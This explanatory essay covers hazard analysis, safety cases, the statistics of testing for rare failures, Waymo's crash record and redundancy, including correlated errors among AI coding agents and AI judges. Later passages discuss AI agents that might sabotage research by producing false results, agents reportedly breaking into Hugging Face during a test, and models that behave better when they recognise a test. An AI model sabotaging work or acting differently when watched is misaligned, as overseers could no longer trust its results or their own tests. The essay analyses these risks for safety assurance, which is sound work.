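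A hazard analysis can consider a failure and still misjudge its severity. In the STPA results that Sulaman and colleagues present, the driver sends a reset signal by using the brakes. They rate an incorrect reset as negligible because automatic braking would still prevent a collision. But they also warn that a missing reset could leave the car braking when it shouldn't, which implies that the reset switches automatic braking off. If so, an incorrect reset would remove the protection they used to justify the negligible rating.

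STPA also gives no estimate of how likely a hazard is. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed formulas for the risk of systems that include AI and found none that explicitly covered how people, machines and organisations work together. They propose multiplying the usual risk estimate by a number between 0 and 2, with values above 1 for an organisation that, for example, trains its operators badly or puts speed before safety. They don't give a formula for calculating this number, so for now it is more a reminder to consider these factors than a measurement.

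### How much the analyses miss

Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found and many more. A trial by the Japanese space agency on an uncrewed spacecraft supports this claim. According to lecture slides by Kim, STPA found everything in the existing fault tree, along with design flaws, software errors and dangerous interactions. Leveson and Thomas both co-authored that trial. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also ranks STPA above another method, which examines what happens when each function of a system goes wrong.

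The study of automatic braking contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything. STPA and FMEA together identified 30 different hazards, of which STPA missed eight and FMEA missed 11. Both methods found the remaining 11. Sulaman and colleagues give 13 shared hazards in their text, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries. They conclude that the methods gave similar results, though STPA described causes in more detail.

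The overlap also allows a rough estimate, by capture-recapture, of how many hazards both methods missed. STPA found 11 of FMEA's 19 hazards, or 58 per cent. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there were about 38 in total, and both methods missed eight. The true number is probably higher, because both methods will find the hazards that are easy to spot. Neither method found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it is designed around a driver who may or may not respond to a warning. The study was small and covered only one system, and matching differently worded hazards requires judgement, but the results are still a good reason to use more than one method.

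Agreement between two analyses doesn't show that either would have predicted a real accident. To measure that, researchers would need the original hazard lists for many systems and a full record of later accidents, so they could count how many had a listed cause. Single cases are easier to find, and Leveson and Thomas mention several in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. They don't say how many such trials there were or how often STPA failed.

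Before some famous accidents, analysts had already identified the hazard. NASA's list of critical shuttle parts, drawn from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), included the rubber-sealed booster joint whose failure destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations usually knew about the hazards behind well-known disasters but did not act on them. But their examples are disasters that investigators studied closely, and with hindsight an investigator can nearly always find somebody who had raised the alarm.

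Developers of AI systems have discovered hazards through failures during use. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model built to work on its own for long periods had failed during internal use in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused that use and created new tests based on the failures.

### Predicted and actual accident rates

Some analysts then calculate how often an accident will happen, usually by combining the failure rates of the parts. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations multiply several small probabilities, get a tiny one, and ignore the risk. The table below compares four predictions with what happened.

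| Prediction | Record | Chance of a record at least this bad if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle managers: one loss in 100,000 flights | Two losses in 135 flights | About 1 in a million |
| Shuttle engineers: one loss in about 100 flights | Two losses in 135 flights | About 39 per cent |
| Reactor core melt: once in 20,000 reactor-years | Three accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years | About 8 per cent |
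| Boeing 787 battery venting: once in 10 million flight hours | Two battery failures in under 100,000 flight hours | Less than 1 in 20,000 |

The shuttle estimates come from the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated *Challenger*. He pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. No programme of test flights could have confirmed that figure. The safety officer at the launch site started from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. After allowing for better technology and extra care, he estimated the risk at about one in 100. Even that was probably optimistic for the early flights, since NASA analysts later put the risk on those flights at around one in ten.

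The reactor estimate comes from the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees to calculate an accident rate for American plants. Applied to the whole world, that rate gives an expected total of one accident in the time that reactors have run so far. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three cores melted. If the rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 per cent. Without Chernobyl, whose reactor was a very different design, the chance of two or more would be about 26 per cent. The study therefore looks optimistic, but the record doesn't show that it was wrong. A review panel said in 1978 that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty, which seems a fairer criticism than calling its central figure false.

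The battery prediction was much less accurate. Leveson and Thomas report that two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. One of the failures also cut power to the valves that should have cleared its smoke. A calculation that treats the battery and the smoke valves as independent can't account for this link.

The engineers' shuttle estimate was the best of the four. It started from the failure rate of similar machines, which includes failures from causes that nobody has thought of. A new kind of autonomous system has no such failure record.

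### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument breaks this main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For automatic braking, the main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe on dry motorways. The smaller claims would be that analysts have identified the hazards and that designers have reduced each one to a tolerable level. The evidence would include the hazard lists, test results and service records.

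Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Rules that specify what companies must install can't keep up with new technology, and a company can obey all of them without understanding its own risks. A safety case requires the company to explain why its system is safe, in a form that others can challenge. It should also reveal when evidence comes from the wrong setting. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which defended a new system on the 737 MAX by citing its success on a military tanker, although the tanker's version differed in important ways.

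### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air in a bay beside one of the tanks. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

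In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. Its analysts had listed a fire as a hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire later broke out, but rated a fuel leak there as improbable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and saved the aircraft.

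He blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to finish. The long record was real but weak evidence about the risk of this fire, because in-flight refuelling was not part of the original design and a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe could go decades without causing an accident.

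### Confirmation bias

Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case method itself leads to the mistake the Nimrod team made. People naturally look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so an engineer who has to write an argument that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. A hazard analyst has the opposite task and succeeds by finding ways the system could kill someone. Leveson wanted reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

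Defenders reply that a good safety case can include this search. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, asks safety case writers to list specific reasons each claim might be false, called defeaters, and to answer them. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method. He recommended shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment, and suggested the name "risk case" because "safety case" implies the conclusion in advance.

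Writing down objections helps only if the person writing them wants to find good ones. A company that needs approval has an incentive to choose objections it can answer, so the task is better given to someone who loses nothing if the project stops. QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that formal independence isn't enough, since an adviser who doesn't read the evidence can't object to it. Leveson's criticism explains persuasively how safety cases go wrong, but it is a less persuasive reason to drop them, because a company can also carry out a hazard analysis carelessly, and this is harder for anyone else to notice without a written argument.

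### Hazard analysis and safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have published frameworks that specify safeguards for different levels of capability. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that none of them describes in detail a structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to an earlier proposal for controlling a possibly untrustworthy AI system, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. This fits the results from engineering, though it is one analysis of one scenario.

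*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developers would train the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The safety case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, good debating requires honesty, the agent will stay honest once it is in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. If reviewers were 90 per cent sure of each claim, and their doubts were independent, they would be only 66 per cent sure of all four.

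The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had three decades of flying to draw on, and AI developers have much less operating experience. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the methods as early-stage and warns that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that future systems with more dangerous capabilities are safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries.

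OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The proposal would require developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement on current practice.

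The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the proposed safeguards. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor agents with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover a model's use after training. They are also mostly a list of precautions, while a safety case would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. That is especially hard for a training run because the model changes as it learns, so the safety case has to cover abilities the model doesn't have yet.

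By 18 November the company had gone further and introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The paper also reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. The reviewers it names, OpenAI's own safety advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, are close to the people who make the safety case.

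In December OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, and they left open who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

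## What testing can show about rare failures

The most direct evidence a safety case can offer that a system works is a long run without a failure. The rarer the failure is supposed to be, the less a run of a given length proves. A week of trials can show that a lift doesn't stick every day, but it is almost no evidence about whether the cable will snap once in a century.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its failures are independent. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). If it fails once in 1,000 hours on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure, so a clean run of that length could easily be luck. Its chance of a clean run of 3,000 hours is only 5 per cent.

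Engineers often ask for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. They need a test so long that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λ*n*) to 0.05 gives the length:

*n* = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. The same calculation works for miles, and the tester can split the hours among many identical machines.

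Testing an airliner's critical systems for long enough to show that they meet the usual safety requirement is impractical. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite that requirement as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The requirement is reasonable, because a critical system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no good reason to exempt software where engineers put numbers on the other risks.

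Road deaths are more common than air disasters but still rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

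The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only show that it is below a limit, a developer would have to continue testing until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

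### Finding and fixing faults

When a program fails in testing, developers repair the fault, and some statistical models use the pace of improvement to predict how reliable the program will become. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out how long this testing and repair would take for six programs that other researchers had debugged. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on about 1 in 1,300 after its sixth. On average, each repair cut its failure rate by about three quarters.

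Butler and Finelli, at NASA, set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights for software that handles ten inputs a second. If the trend continued, this program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Across all six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

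Testers can sometimes run a program faster than it runs in use. For a system that receives one input a minute, testing at 1,000 times normal speed shortens the wait for the last fault to between 19 and 66 years. Flight controls gain much less, because they already process ten or more inputs a second and testers must also check whether each answer is right.

Testing and repair bring diminishing gains in reliability because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can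 also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and testing can rule this out only if the repaired program is run for a long time.

### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance is 91 per cent for the next 100 hours but only 50 per cent for the next 1,000, and it is 50 per cent for any second run as long as the first.

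This result is compatible with the rule of three, by which a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 hours can be 95 per cent confident that the average time between failures is more than about 330 hours. The true average could be 500 hours or 50,000, and the even odds come from averaging over all the possibilities.

Starting with "no opinion" is itself an assumption, and a different one would change the odds. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula for the chance of a further *t* hours without failure, after *t*₀ failure-free hours of testing, is ((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ, where *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed beforehand. With *a* set to 1, *b* acts like failure-free hours that the observer assumes before testing begins. Someone who wants a 50 per cent chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only 1,000, has to start by assuming 999,000. In that case,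 99.9 per cent of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

### Other reasons to trust a system

Builders can gain extra confidence in a physical structure by testing it beyond normal conditions. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one. Software doesn't have this continuity, so a program that controls a vehicle safely at 40 miles an hour may fail at 20 because of a particular combination of inputs.

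A company can point to its record with earlier products. If all *n* products built with a development method have met their targets, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent, leaving an 8 per cent chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

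Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but not that the description suits the real world. The software on the Tupolev that ran off a Moscow runway in 2012 did what its designers intended, so proving that it did would not have prevented the accident. Combining a good record, a proof and a long test without failures is better than relying on any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the combination to be enough for the most demanding targets.

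They accept that some complex systems are extremely reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from the operating record of many copies after the company had put them into service.

### Simulation

Simulation can produce far more miles than a test fleet, and it can include events too dangerous to stage on a road. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that surrounds a driving program with realistic traffic instead of running a fixed list of scenarios. In the paper's test runs, which numbered about 6,000, a simulated car using the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles. The paper compares this with a human rate of about one crash every 540,000 miles.

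The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the test covered its decisions but not its ability to see. Real performance could be worse. The result is still useful because even if the simulated crash rate were a hundred times too high, the software would be far worse than a person. Showing that a car has fewer than one death per 100 million miles is much harder, because the simulator would have to reproduce the rarest events on the road at the right frequency.

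Waymo, a robotaxi company, used simulation to replay fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page of crash statistics, reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids some mistakes that kill people. The replays can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because every crash in the sample began with a human driver.

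### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has now driven far enough for direct statistics on many kinds of crash. Its peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the 7.1-million-mile study, in which Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. For the 56.7-million-mile study, eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes.

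Waymo's latest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crash severity | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

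The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because people don't report every crash, Waymo also assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The other two rows aren't corrected for unreported crashes.

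Chance is not a plausible explanation either. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even a true average of nine over this distance would be 84 per cent below the human figure, and cars with that average would have three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, did an independent comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving car companies had to report even trivial contacts, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Many reports were duplicates, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents. Of these, 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation in control and enough detail to classify. The researchers judged that only 22 per cent of these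 crashes were worth reporting to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The second figure is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis avoid hitting things by braking so abruptly that other vehicles hit them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

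The two analyses agree less well on San Francisco, where IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent and Waymo claims 90 per cent for injury crashes. They cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars work and where people crash more. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but its result depends on how well the company has modelled the risk of each district.

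The average human driver is also a low standard. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If attentive, sober drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo would have 64 per cent fewer than they do, compared with 82 per cent fewer than the average driver. The real figure is unknown because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Insurance data address the related objection that robotaxis do better simply because they are newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

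Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with low speed limits, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets are milder, so part of the reduction in serious injuries may come from where the cars drive. But Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. People crash more often late at night, so if its taxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the comparison understates the taxis' safety.

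The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. It doesn't cover other companies, because they don't publish their mileage and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses.

### Deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it counts together with serious injuries.

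The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. A proper test would use the death rate on the streets where Waymo drives. If that rate is lower, the test would require more driving.

If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by the same proportion as serious injuries, the reduction is about 95 per cent. This is plausible, since speeding and drunk driving kill many people and the software is designed to avoid both. But the reduction in deaths could be smaller if the software has a rare fault that causes unusually severe crashes. In 2023 a car from Waymo's former competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and probably made her injuries worse. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

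### New places

Every calculation so far assumes that the system will face the same conditions in use as in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The cities in Waymo's statistics have little snow, so its record is not evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar concern because the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

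Early results from a new city also cover few miles, so they can make a fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample from its first months there. Over 21 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city. In Atlanta, the company lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes after 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Zero crashes of this kind is much stronger evidence in Los Angeles, where the expected number was about ten.

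### New software

Waymo's statistics combine all its software releases. If each release counted as a new system, the test would have to start again every time. Quartz put the company's total at over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet covered roughly 50 million in the next three months. The table shows how long the whole fleet, driving at that pace, would have to run one release without a crash of the given kind to show with 95 per cent confidence that the release is safer than human drivers.

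| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under two days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About four weeks |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million | Over 16 months |

Even with a fleet of this size, a company that updates its software more than once every 16 months therefore cannot complete the test for deaths on a single version.

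Restarting testing from zero is too strict for a small change to a part that can't affect the rest. Engineers have long built trust in machines by changing a proven design a little at a time. This argument is weaker for software that learns from data, because retraining it for one situation can change how it behaves in others.

Waymo answers that it evaluates every release before putting it on the road, and that its crash record shows the evaluation works. This argument relies on the method's past success, so Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies. If 20 releases in a row had been safe, the chance that the next one is safe would be about 95 per cent. That is a good reason to continue, but the remaining 5 per cent is a good reason to introduce each release gradually.

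### Opponents and systems that recognise a test

Random testing measures how often a failure happens by chance, which is of little use when someone is trying to cause it. Suppose a camera misreads a stop sign when stickers cover it in a certain pattern, which happens in one image out of a billion. A tester will almost certainly never see this failure, but a vandal who discovers the pattern can produce it at every junction in town. The US military's policy on autonomous weapons calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of.

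The statistics are also valid only if a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made millions of diesel cars behave differently, using software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The cars passed repeatedly but emitted far more on the road.

An AI model might do something similar without anyone intending it, if it behaves better when it notices signs that a task is artificial. Suppose a model does something harmful in one real task out of 1,000, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure should show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. A model that fails at exactly that rate would normally have only a 5 per cent chance of passing all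 3,000, but this one has a 74 per cent chance. If it recognised every test, it would pass however many were run.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by drawing tasks from real use, and they can check for recognition by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour afterwards. A difference doesn't prove that the model recognised the tests. For example, OpenAI's long-running model failed in internal use in 2026 in ways that evaluations had not revealed, but the tests may have been too short or too unlike the work.

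## Backup components and layers of safeguards

Redundancy means having more than one component or safeguard for the same function, so that one can fail without harm. Testers can show that a pump fails to start less than once in 1,000 attempts, but they can't start it often enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion, so engineers install more than one pump. If each of two pumps fails on one attempt in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one attempt in a million. Adding a third such pump lowers the figure to one in a billion.

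### Shared causes

This multiplication is valid only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Two pumps in the same basement can flood together, and a mechanic who misreads the manual may fit the wrong seal to both. The simplest model of common-cause failure assumes that a share β of each pump's failures has a cause that disables both. If each pump fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

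β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts (*p* = 0.001), and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both pumps (β = 0.1). The probability that a shared cause disables both is then β*p*, or 0.0001. The probability that both fail independently on the same attempt is less than a hundredth of that. Both pumps therefore fail about once in 10,000 attempts, 100 times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

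| Pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

A third pump adds almost no protection if the shared causes of failure disable all three. Putting two pumps in separate rooms might reduce β, the share of a pump's failures that come from shared causes, to 1 per cent. If each pump has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, that lowers the chance of both failing to about one in 91,000.

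The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), lists this model alongside more detailed ones. β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare, so analysts have to pool data from many plants. Buying different makes of a machine only partly protects against shared failures. The NRC points out that emergency generators with different designs will probably still share an environment and maintenance practices.

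### Programs written separately

A spare copy of a program does not protect against the program's faults, because the copy has the same ones. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write their own program from the same specification, and the computer runs them all and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran the resulting 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.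 Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs.

Two or more versions of the program failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two inputs. One shared mistake was in checking whether three radar points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer omitted the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one version to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of the same inputs.

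Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's result on casual methods, classroom programmers and too little testing. They said that their own study of six programs had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the six-program study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed together. Such a count could miss joint failures, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

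NASA also led a study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which confirmed that failures were not independent. The team included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics. The result settles the narrow question of independence in Knight and Leveson's favour. Nobody had compared two methods of writing the programs on the same problem, so it was still unclear whether a stricter method would make shared failures rarer.

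Knight and Leveson report that voting among three versions of a program reduced failures from 700 inputs in a million for a single version to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, so a designer who assumed independence would have expected a failure rate about 40 times lower than the real one.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. Testing a pair of programs would take as impractically long as testing a single one.

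AI has made it easier to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents from several companies, and 48 of the agents' 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 that would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

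Ron and colleagues consider voting among three programs useful because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of the failures by individual programs. The others failed about 173 times on average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. The rest averaged 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, because two of the three programs usually shared the same mistake and outvoted the third.

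A larger study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results. It tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 per cent.

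### AI models that check each other

AI developers also use one model to evaluate another's answers or monitor it for dangerous behaviour. This redundancy works only if the checker detects mistakes that the other model misses.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers from pairs that already had a trusted verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each model is wrong 8 per cent of the time, a second model repeats about 62 per cent of the first one's errors, instead of 8 per cent.

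Adding judges brings diminishing returns. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, they provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by asking five small models in two ways and found a correlation of about 0.21, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide as much evidence as five independent ones.

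Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more varied. Six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A designer may have to choose between the most accurate panel and the one whose members are least likely to make the same mistakes.

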